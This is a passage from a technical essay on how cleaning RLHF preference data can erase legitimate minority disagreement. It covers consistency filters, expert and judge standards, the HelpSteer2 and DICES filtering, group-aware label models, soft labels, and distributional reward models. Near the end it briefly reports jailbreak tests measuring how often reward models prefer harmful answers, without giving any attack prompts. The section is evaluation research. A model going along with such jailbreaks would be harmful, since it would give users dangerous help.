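Ordinary detectors can't identify contested pairs. When Zhang and colleagues used a small reward margin as a sign of divergence, standard Bradley-Terry reward models had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. A language model used as a judge chose a winner in 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73% of the pairs on which people agreed. A confident verdict against a label therefore doesn't mean that most people would agree with the verdict.

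### How a forced choice creates disagreement

Two people can also agree about both responses and still give them opposite preference labels. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants judge responses separately instead of choosing between them. The study used 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, each with three AI responses. Three participants marked each response as acceptable or not and explained why. For 85 of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority.

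Chua and colleagues illustrate this with the date of Malaysia's independence. One answer is 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. Two people who accept both answers would each have to pick one in an ordinary comparison. If they picked differently, the dataset would show a disagreement even though they both accept both answers, and a detector might flag one of the labels. This could happen often, since participants accepted more than one response in 225 of 321 judgments.

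The 85 prompts are weaker evidence of shared reasons. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support, close to the actual 79%. This result shows that people often accept several answers, but the evidence that they had coherent reasons comes from their written explanations. In one of four example prompts that Chua and colleagues present, about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted practical workplace advice, and two also accepted an answer that discussed language and national identity.

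Choosing a single winner also made the support look more uneven than it was. The first response won 57 prompts and the second won 36, although the second had slightly more acceptances overall. The top responses were tied in 44 prompts, so tie-breaking may explain some of the first response's lead.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Some labels may not express any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues take this idea from survey research in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave practically random answers, which researchers call non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response and suggest a treatment for each.

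| Type | What lies behind the answer | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | no preference, only the need to answer | exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | a judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | inattention or confusion about the task | fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | a real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | use for training |

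They propose four ways to test whether an annotator's answers are consistent: repeating a question at different times, rewording it, changing the order of the responses, and asking several questions that involve the same value. They expect answers that change over time to point to non-attitudes, and answers that change with the wording to point to constructed preferences.

To test consistency over time, they used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbot responses. They found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Only 65 of those 136 had identical responses, so in the others the annotator may have had a good reason to change the score. Of the 65, 44 were exact repeats that also came from the same model, and their scores differed by 35 points on average.

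Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite reply to "Hello". Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model; the answer could be called balanced or evasive. One of the measurement artifacts was a response that only repeated the user's prompt and received scores of 47 and 1.

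The figure of 25 in 44 doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings, because the 44 cases include only repeats with inconsistent scores. The researchers also inferred the types from the content, since they couldn't observe what an annotator was thinking. They classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could see no plausible basis for a preference. But the ratings came from longer conversations, and an annotator annoyed by an earlier answer might have scored a polite reply low.

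None of the inconsistencies on subjective or value-laden content counted as a non-attitude. The clearest noise was therefore on content where few people would hold a minority view that could be lost by changing the data. A changed score also doesn't necessarily mean a reversed preference, because someone can score both responses lower on a bad day and still rank them the same way.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect of wording using PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. On four other pairs, where one prompt seemed clearly worse, annotators rated the other prompt as more harmful by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases.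 A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent or worse, and some annotators may have seen differences that the researcher didn't.

### What a consistency filter changed

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what happens when a developer keeps only the more consistent annotators. PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so they grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and theme:

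$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of their ratings chosen at random}}.$$

A low ratio means that an annotator rates prompts on the same theme more similarly than prompts in general. Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

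The 18.6% figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, 17 prompts flipped when the simulation drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when it drew only from the less consistent half. It is unclear whether the 18.6% covers only the 17 flips or both sets. With five annotators per prompt, some flips may also be due to chance.

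Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the result as a bias toward permissiveness among unstable annotators. But random scores average about 50, so someone who rates clearly harmful prompts at random will also look permissive. If that explains the result, the filter removes noise and brings the average closer to what people think.

The filter could also be removing a real difference in judgment. An annotator who scores five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from harmless to serious can get a high ratio, even if they would repeat every score exactly, while someone who gives all five about 95 gets a low one. The filter may therefore favour annotators who condemn a whole theme over those who judge case by case, which would also raise the average harm score. The data contain no exact repeats, so they can't show how much each explanation contributes.

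Annotators' traits aren't enough to tell an error from a minority preference either. In a model of 97 annotators, demographic, political and psychological variables explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. A check on which groups the filter had removed would probably have found little wrong, even though the remaining annotators were stricter.

Treating every unusual label as a minority view would preserve a lot of noise, since no set of values explains the three scores for one "Hello". But a consistency test can change which view prevails, even though it doesn't directly use annotators' strictness. Before using such a filter, a developer can compare the average ratings and majority verdicts with and without it, and have the annotators it would exclude rate some of the same items again.

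### When someone steadily reads the question differently

Consistency tests can't detect an annotator who interprets the question in an unusual way and sticks to that interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. Each could give the same answers months apart, regardless of order or wording. Their labels would still differ, although all three might choose the same response if asked which was more informative.

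Finding such differences requires other methods, such as interviewing annotators about how they understood the instructions or asking for their reasons. Researchers can also look for differential item functioning, where groups who answer most related questions alike answer a particular one differently. If the cause is an ambiguous instruction, reversing the minority's labels won't remove the ambiguity. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question, for instance by asking about accuracy and tone separately.

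Stricter instructions can make annotators agree without making their labels more meaningful. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence in which the researchers concentrated on getting annotators to agree. Their categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same class as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, though few viewers would group them together.

Whether an unusual interpretation is an error depends on what annotators were told to judge. If they were told to choose the more accurate answer, choosing one for its warmth is an error, even if an annotator does so consistently. But in Anthropic-HH, annotators were mostly left to decide what "helpful" meant, so one who took it to include kindness, and chose the warm reply to "God bless" for that reason, followed the instructions.

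## Whose preferences does cleaning remove?

Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers, X and Y. Seventy prefer X, thirty prefer Y, and all of them record their preference correctly. A reward model that fits these labels gives X a 0.70 probability of being preferred to Y. A detector that flags labels with negative margins follows the majority, as robust estimators do, so it flags all 30 labels for Y and none for X, even though those 30 labels are correct.

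### What cleaning does to a 70–30 split

If the developer deletes 15 of the 30 Y labels, 70 X labels remain against 15 Y labels, and the fitted probability of X rises to 0.82. Halving the weight of all 30 Y labels has the same effect. Relabelling 15 of them as X gives 85 against 15, which raises the probability to 0.85. Deleting all 30 leaves a unanimous dataset, and nobody who receives it can tell that the annotators disagreed.

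How much of this reaches users depends on β, the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. DPO scores an answer as β log(π/π_ref), so the margin $m$ between X and Y determines how often the trained model gives each answer:

$$\frac{\pi(X)}{\pi(Y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(X)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y)} \; e^{m/\beta}.$$

Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty has the same ideal solution. The table assumes the starting model gives X and Y equally often. The last three columns show how often the trained model gives X.

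| Treatment of the 30 labels for Y | Fitted probability of X | β = 5 (strong penalty) | β = 1 | β = 0.1 (weak penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 70% | 54% | 70% | 99.98% |
| Delete half, or halve their weight | 82% | 58% | 82% | over 99.99% |
| Reverse half | 85% | 59% | 85% | over 99.99% |
| Delete all | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is a limit that real training only approaches.

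With a strong penalty, the trained model still gives Y often, and removing half of the Y labels lowers Y's share by about four percentage points. At β = 1, the model gives the two answers in the same proportions as the labels, so the same deletion cuts Y's share from 30% to 18%. With a weak penalty, the model is strongly optimised and almost always gives X, whether or not anyone cleans the data. Deleting half of the Y labels raises the odds of X from about 4,800 to one to almost five million to one, a change no user would notice.

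Cleaning matters more when opinion is closely divided, because it can change which side the model favours. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported continued privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. If these answers were preference labels, a model trained at β = 0.1 would favour continued privileges about 55% of the time. If a fifth of the labels supporting privileges were deleted, it would do so only 12% of the time. The deletions would also affect groups unevenly, since 73% of Malay respondents supported continued privileges, compared with at most 35% of East Malaysian respondents.

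Cleaning can also remove evidence that a less popular answer is better for some prompts. Suppose half of the prompts come from users who sound upset. On those prompts, 55% of annotators prefer Y, a warm reply, but on the others only 5% do, so Y gets 30% of all labels. A reward model reads the prompt, so it can learn to score the warm reply higher for upset users. Now suppose a language-model judge always favours X, and the developer deletes half of the labels that disagree with the judge. Y's share on the upset users' prompts drops from 55% to 38%, so X wins there too. If the penalty is weak, nearly everyone then gets X.

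### How Bob learns to agree with Alice

A label counts as an error only by some standard, which somebody has to supply. In their second experiment, Min and colleagues simulated two annotators, Alice the "expert" and Bob the "non-expert", who differ only in their priorities. Each annotator weights the HelpSteer2 ratings of a response's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and prefers the response with the higher weighted total. The table gives the weights for Alice and for the first of five versions of Bob.

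| | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.04 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| Bob | 1.1 | 1 | 3.1 | 3 |

Alice and Bob use the same ratings, so they never disagree about whether an answer is correct or how wordy it is. When two answers are equally correct and coherent but the second is one point more complex and two points more verbose, Alice scores the second 0.19 lower than the first and Bob scores it 9.1 higher. They therefore choose different winners, although neither has misread anything.

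The experiment then moves Bob towards Alice:

1. Bob labels 8,218 training pairs, and a reward model trains on his labels.
2. Alice labels a few hundred other pairs, which become the target set.
3. Influence scores rank Bob's labels by how much they raise the loss on Alice's pairs. The worse half counts as probably mislabelled, although Bob's labels match Alice's preferences on about 73% of the training pairs.
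4. A linear classifier finds the four weights that best separate the two halves, and Bob adopts them.

Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%. The cosine similarity between their weights, which is 1 when one set is a positive multiple of the other, rose by 0.45. About 50 pairs from Alice were enough. The experiment changed how Bob labels pairs and didn't delete any labels, but a developer could use the same scores to decide which of his existing labels to delete.

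Alice's labels are a more sensible basis for a reward model than Bob's, since he gives verbosity almost three times the weight of correctness. Her weights are the ones the HelpSteer2 developers found best for RewardBench, so an expert in this experiment is someone whose priorities suit that benchmark. But the calculation doesn't use her expertise. If Bob had labelled the target set and Alice the training pairs, the same steps would have pulled her towards his priorities.

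Cleaning would also remove a milder, legitimate difference in taste. Suppose Bob cared about correctness exactly as much as Alice does but preferred fuller explanations, as a student might. His labels would still raise the loss on Alice's pairs whenever two answers were equally correct and the longer one explained more, so influence scores would tend to flag those labels.

### Where the standard comes from

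The target sets for length were a choice of the same kind. Min and colleagues built them from 6,121 validation pairs, in which the longer response had won 3,492 times and the shorter one 2,629 times. The target set of short winners therefore represents the minority preference on length. Using it was reasonable in a test with planted length errors, but as described earlier, switching to the long winners nearly reversed the detector's ranking. With real data, a developer's choice between these sets largely determines which annotators will look mistaken.

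Using experts doesn't avoid the choice. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations from 123 people in the United States, and had trust-and-safety experts rate the same conversations. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. On 30% of all the conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and most of the crowd said "safe", and on 4% the reverse happened. Taking the experts as the standard makes the crowd look wrong on the 30%, about 105 conversations, while taking the crowd as the standard makes the experts look overcautious there. The experts may recognise dangers that other people miss, or they may apply company rules that other people don't share, and we can't tell which from the labels alone.

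Outside reward models reflect the preferences of whoever labelled their training data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that the dataset's annotators were all based in the United States. If a developer used a reward model trained on that dataset to check labels from Malaysia, some flags would mark mistakes and others would mark differences between Malaysian and American preferences.

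Adding more models to the vote helps only if they learned from different people. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries, in which the models' preferences varied far less than the people's. Several language-model judges can therefore unanimously reject a label that many people would accept.

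A developer can give the judge written rules, but somebody has to interpret them. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) discusses a rule that outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is ambiguous, and any clarification favours some people's understanding of those values over others'. A simpler rule against offensive language leaves open whether a lesson may quote a slur. The judge will flag every annotator who decided such cases differently from how it does.

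### Which groups disagree with the majority?

To measure directly whose preferences cleaning removes, researchers could clean a preference dataset with known annotators and count how many of each annotator's labels were removed. The cleaning experiments described in earlier sections compared the models trained on the data and did not make this count, although other researchers may have done so.

Many datasets lack the information needed for such a count. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found the developers of major language models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, report nothing about who the annotators were. It also found that 48 datasets settle disagreements by simple majority and nine discard the items on which annotators disagreed.

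Deleting minority labels can remove a larger share of one group's labels than another's. Suppose that 80 of the 100 annotators in the opening example belong to group A, where 75% prefer X, and 20 belong to group B, which splits evenly. The total is still 70 to 30. Deleting every label for Y removes a quarter of group A's labels and half of group B's, so group B's share of the dataset falls from 20% to 14%. Its ten remaining labels all favour X, which hides the group's even split.

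Studies of majority labels provide indirect evidence that real groups differ in this way. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how well each annotator's labels matched the majority label, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators, about a third had very low agreement with the majority. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant gap. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

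The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation is about 0.26. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen Black annotator would match the majority better than a randomly chosen White annotator about 45% of the time. The significance test appears to use 2,390 observations, far more than there are annotators, so the result may be less certain than it looks. The labels also record sentiment, not preferences between two responses.

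DICES comes closer to the question because Aroyo and colleagues, who developed it, dropped 19 of its 123 raters after the work was done. They did so for poor quality, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The difference between the published counts before and after the removal shows who was dropped.

| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
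| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Gen Z | 56 | 7 | 13% |
| Millennial | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| Gen X and older | 31 | 4 | 13% |

The filter removed men almost three times as often as women. A gap this large would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred, but the raters were grouped in three different ways, so one such gap isn't very surprising. The removed men may have been careless. The filter's criteria concern how people worked more than what they thought, although somebody who sincerely found every conversation safe would have looked the same as somebody who clicked "safe" without reading. Men's share of the raters fell only modestly, from 50% to 45%. By contrast, when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered harm ratings for consistency, the majority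 verdict changed on some prompts.

### What different groups teach a model

Losing a group's labels matters only if training on them would have changed what the model learned. Ali and colleagues tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated responses to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness and other qualities. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

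The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models with DPO, using equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. These differences are statistically significant but small, and people within each group also disagreed a good deal with one another. GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores, so which group's model scored higher on emotional awareness depended on how GPT-4o-mini rates it.

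In another experiment, they changed how they handled disagreement in the training data. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with models without fine-tuning. The example counts are upper limits or estimates based on the size of the dataset.

| Ratings used for training | Examples | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | up to 1,761 | −0.229 |
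| The majority rating | up to 1,761 | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | up to 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that majority votes and consensus filters suppress minority perspectives and weaken alignment. The consensus filter, which is close to deleting every contested example, did by far the worst. But it probably left about a twentieth as many ratings, which could explain much of the difference.

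The comparison with averaging is more informative, because averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating with at most a third as many examples. The quantity of data therefore can't be the whole explanation. But an average doesn't preserve a minority view as a separate opinion. If three people rate a response 1, 1 and 5, the rounded average is 2, which none of them chose. The experiment is good evidence that dissenting ratings contain useful information about toxicity, but it doesn't show whether the people who gave them would be happier with the resulting model.

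### How HelpSteer2 dropped outlying ratings

HelpSteer2 is a widely used preference dataset whose filtering removed disagreement between annotators. Three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated the response. This happened for about a fifth of responses, judging by the average of 3.41 annotators per response. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three ratings that agreed best. Their data vendor also removed ratings from annotators it considered untrustworthy and from those who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, Wang and colleagues dropped pairs in which the remaining helpfulness ratings of either response still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Altogether, the filtering removed about half of all annotations.

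Suppose the first three ratings of a response are 4, 4 and 1, and the next two are 4 and 1. Three people love the response and two dislike it, and the average is 2.8. The rule keeps only the three 4s, so the response enters the dataset with a perfect score and no sign of disagreement. It also passes the final check, which uses only the remaining ratings.

Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the early collection to 0.706 and then to 0.791 after the last filter. Some of that improvement is probably real, because Wang and colleagues also clarified the guidelines and had people review the annotations, but some is automatic, because keeping the three closest of five ratings makes even random ratings agree better. Wang and colleagues knew that differences in ratings could reflect taste, and chose the 2-point limit partly for that reason. A reward model trained on the result reached 92.0%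 on RewardBench, the best score at the time. But RewardBench assigns one correct winner to each pair, so it can't be used to find out what the excluded annotators would have wanted.

Removing annotators for low agreement carries a particular danger. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse what happens when a company checks annotators against an expert. Let $\eta$ be the share of pairs that an annotator reads attentively, with random clicks on the rest. If an attentive annotator picks X with probability $p$ and the expert picks it with probability $p_e$, they agree with probability

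$$\tfrac12 + 2\eta\,\bigl(p-\tfrac12\bigr)\bigl(p_e-\tfrac12\bigr).$$

Suppose the expert picks X 90% of the time. An attentive annotator from a group that picks X 75% of the time agrees with the expert on 70% of such pairs, while one from a group that picks X only 40% of the time agrees on 42%. An annotator who clicks at random agrees on 50%. A rule that removes the annotators with the lowest agreement would therefore remove the attentive annotator from the second group before the one who clicks at random. Comparing annotators with their own earlier answers avoids this mistake.

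### Uncleaned data also misrepresents people

Keeping every label doesn't guarantee fairness to minorities, because random clicks can make a small minority look much larger than it is. Suppose that 90% of people prefer X, but 30% of the annotators click at random. X then gets 78% of the labels and Y gets 22%, and about two thirds of the Y labels come from random clicks. Deleting half of the Y labels, which distorted the honest 70–30 split, here raises X's share to 88%, close to the true 90%.

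Bots and hostile users also distort preference data, as the flagged Arena votes described earlier did, and so do people who label a great deal. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) notes that crowdsourcing platforms often set no limit on how much one person may annotate, so a dataset may mainly reflect its busiest contributors. One hate-speech dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues examined has 86,529 annotations from just 18 people, nearly 5,000 each on average. If one of them has an unusual taste, it appears in thousands of labels and can look like the view of a sizeable group.

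Sometimes the bias comes from the majority of annotators. If most of them reward length out of habit, those who prefer a short, correct answer are a minority in the raw data. A target set whose winning answers are short can restore their influence, while leaving the labels unchanged would keep them outvoted.

Recruitment can underrepresent some groups before any labelling begins. Ali and colleagues aimed for a balanced sample but still ended up with too few conservatives, older adults and members of gender minorities. In the example with two groups, suppose that A and B each make up half of the population, but B supplied only 20 of the 100 annotators. In the population, 62.5% of people prefer X. In the uncleaned labels the figure is 70%, and deleting half of the labels for Y raises it to 82%. Keeping all the labels avoids the error caused by deletion but doesn't correct the one caused by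 recruitment.

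## How can a dataset be cleaned without losing legitimate disagreement?

A detector trained on everyone's labels compares each annotator with the whole group, so it flags unusual views as readily as mistakes. Comparing annotators with their own other choices, or with people who share their views, makes it easier to separate unusual views from mistakes. Developers can also change what a reward model learns when annotators disagree, which gives them less reason to remove the minority's labels.

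### Comparing annotators with themselves

The most direct comparison is to show the same person the same pair twice. The model of attentive and random answers described earlier, from *How Humans Help LLMs* by Liu and colleagues, shows what this reveals. If an annotator reads a share η of pairs attentively and then picks X with probability $p$, two independent answers agree with probability

$$\tfrac12 + 2\eta^2\bigl(p-\tfrac12\bigr)^2 .$$

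How often an annotator repeats an earlier answer doesn't depend on which side they take. An attentive annotator who picks X 90% of the time repeats an earlier answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and so does one who picks X only 10% of the time. The method can't distinguish a careful reader with no preference from someone clicking at random, because both score 50%.

Retests assess annotators, so to assess a label that nobody has repeated, a developer has to predict it from the annotator's other choices. This works only if annotators have stable habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found such habits in VariErr, the dataset of labels with explanations described earlier. One annotator chose "neither" most often, and another chose "contradiction" most often. But VariErr has only four annotators, and favouring one category is a much simpler habit than preferring warm replies.

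Annotators can also highlight the words that decided their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used such highlights to study posts that annotators labelled differently, mainly because they disagreed about whether a post was hateful or just offensive. For each pair of annotators who disagreed, it divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had. This overlap was at least 0.3 for 73% of pairs and above 0.5 for 58%, so most pairs had apparently read the same content and judged it differently. This is weaker evidence of careful annotation than it seems, since a careless annotator would probably highlight an obvious slur too.

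### Comparing annotators within a group

A single annotator may have too few labels to reveal a pattern, but a group may have enough. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, assume that labels arise as follows:

1. Each group has one true label for each item, and the groups' labels may differ.
2. Each annotator pays attention with their own probability θ.
3. An attentive annotator gives the group's label. An inattentive one answers from personal habit, such as always clicking the first option.

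The method then finds the group labels and attention rates that best fit the data. For example, three annotators from group A might choose X while two from group B choose Y. A majority vote would reject both Y labels. If each annotator is attentive 80% of the time and otherwise guesses evenly, each gives their group's label with probability 0.9. The odds that group B prefers Y are 0.9² to 0.1², or 81 to 1, so the method keeps both labels.

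If every pair had only one label from group B, there would be nothing to compare that label with. Preference datasets usually have one annotator per pair, so they need extra labels before anyone can use this method.

Ivey and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in the minority group. Its estimates of how attentive annotators were had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that assumes one correct label per item. Smaller groups needed more labels per item. When a group made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its views with 92% accuracy, but a group of 10% would have needed more than 15. The simulated data satisfied the method's main assumption, that everyone in a group agrees.

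Real groups are less uniform. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on majority or raw labels, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness ratings. The groups were based on age, race, gender and education, which may not be what divides people about offensiveness. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators by how they label. Its clusters of annotators who tend to agree gave better predictions than majority votes or a separate model for each annotator. This approach also avoids collecting sensitive personal data, although a cluster can consist of people who share a bad labelling habit.

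### Separating facts from tastes

Neither comparison can excuse a false statement. A response that says the Car2Go app will unlock the car is still wrong, even if many annotators who prefer long answers choose it.

Kraus and Kroll's scale from observable facts to personal judgments also has a middle type, in which guidelines can define the answer well but some cases remain ambiguous. In their example task, identifying religious opinion, they expect annotators to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual, but to disagree about an expression of pity that ends in "Bless them!", partly depending on where the annotators live.

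For flagged pairs, this suggests checking factual claims against a source and reversing labels that turn out to be wrong, whoever gave them. It also suggests asking a clearer question when a pair is ambiguous, and comparing the label with the annotator's other labels when the choice is a matter of taste. A language-model judge is most useful for the factual pairs. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) points out that checking labels against a language model's predictions treats every differing perspective as invalid.

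### Keeping the individual labels

These comparisons require individual labels and a code identifying each annotator. Xu and colleagues note that the original HelpSteer2 release contained only average scores. The individual ratings came later. Averages hide disagreements such as the earlier example of three ratings of 4 and two of 1.

When a pair has several labels, a developer can train on the share of annotators who chose each label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that these shares are a better target than any single vote. If six of ten annotators prefer the detached reply to "God bless", and the model predicts that preference with probability $p$, a soft label of 0.6 with a weight of 10 pushes the margin by $10(0.6-p)$. Ten separate labels give the same total, because six push by $1-p$ and four by $-p$.

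In practice, soft labels, which average people's votes, can give slightly different results from individual labels drawn at random. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared the two on CIFAR-10H, a set of images with labels from many people. Given all the labels, both methods had a calibration error (the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for majority labels. When each image had only a few labels, individual labels did better than soft labels in all 12 comparisons. Averaging votes is therefore unnecessary, and may be slightly harmful when votes are few.

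Repeated labels are expensive, but learning how opinion divides doesn't always require them. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) compared two ways to spend the same budget when training a language model as a judge: ten labels on each of 5,000 prompts, or one label on each of 50,000. With a suitable scoring rule, single labels also lead to the right probabilities on average, because labels on similar prompts substitute for repeated labels on one prompt. Single labels can't show whether a particular pair is contested, so a developer still needs repeated labels on some of the data.

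Developers with only majority labels can also get some of the benefit of training on splits by adjusting a model's probabilities. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studied ratings of how severe cyberbullying comments were, with five annotators per comment. A model trained on majority labels was overconfident. Adjusting its probabilities, still using only majority labels, closed 58% of the gap to the best score that five labels per comment allow. Training on the full distributions closed 70%. The adjustment can therefore recover much of the split, but not who held which view.

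### How an ordinary reward model adds up disagreement

Even with every label intact, an ordinary reward model combines opinions in a particular way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when something the model can't see, such as the annotator's identity, affects the labels. They prove that the model then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others:

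$$\text{Borda count of } a = \text{average over the other responses } b \text{ of } P(a \text{ beats } b).$$

The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is compared equally often, and that the model can give each response any score. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice.

Borda count can favour a compromise. For example, if 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B wins even though most annotators rank A first.

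| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

Most people prefer A to B, but B wins the Borda count because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. Suppose a developer flags the minority's labels against A and reverses a quarter of them. A then beats each of the others 70% of the time, which gives it a Borda count of 0.70 against 0.65 for B. Reversing more than a sixth of those labels makes A the winner. Cleaning can therefore replace an answer that everyone ranks first or second with one that a large minority ranks last.

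Borda count can also disadvantage minorities, because it ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If reading about it makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and benefits the other 20% by 20 points each, the average benefit is 3.2 points. But 80% of the labels oppose it, so the reward model scores it low, even though every label is honest and none has been removed or changed. Comparisons alone can't fix this, because users who hardly care could give the same labels.

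### Giving each response a range of scores

Soft labels leave another ambiguity. A split near 50–50 gives a small margin whether people find two responses almost equal or feel strongly in opposite directions. Distributional reward models try to represent the difference by giving each response a range of scores. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the range is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and

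$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Their second version, the categorical model, learns a probability for each of several fixed scores and can represent two opposed camps.

They tested both on Anthropic-HH, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model wasn't given the criterion used for each judgment. They measured how much of the variation in scores the responses explained. For the normal version, this was 89% on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but 53% on the two combined, so the model had detected a hidden source of disagreement.

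The next test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. The models in the "cautious" rows score each response by the lowest 1% of its range instead of its mean.

| Reward model | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
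| Normal distribution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range helped only when combined with cautious scoring, which gives whoever dislikes a response most something close to a veto. That is sensible for burglary advice, but for the replies to "God bless" it would probably favour whichever reply offended nobody. The developer is still choosing whose preferences prevail, but later in the process.

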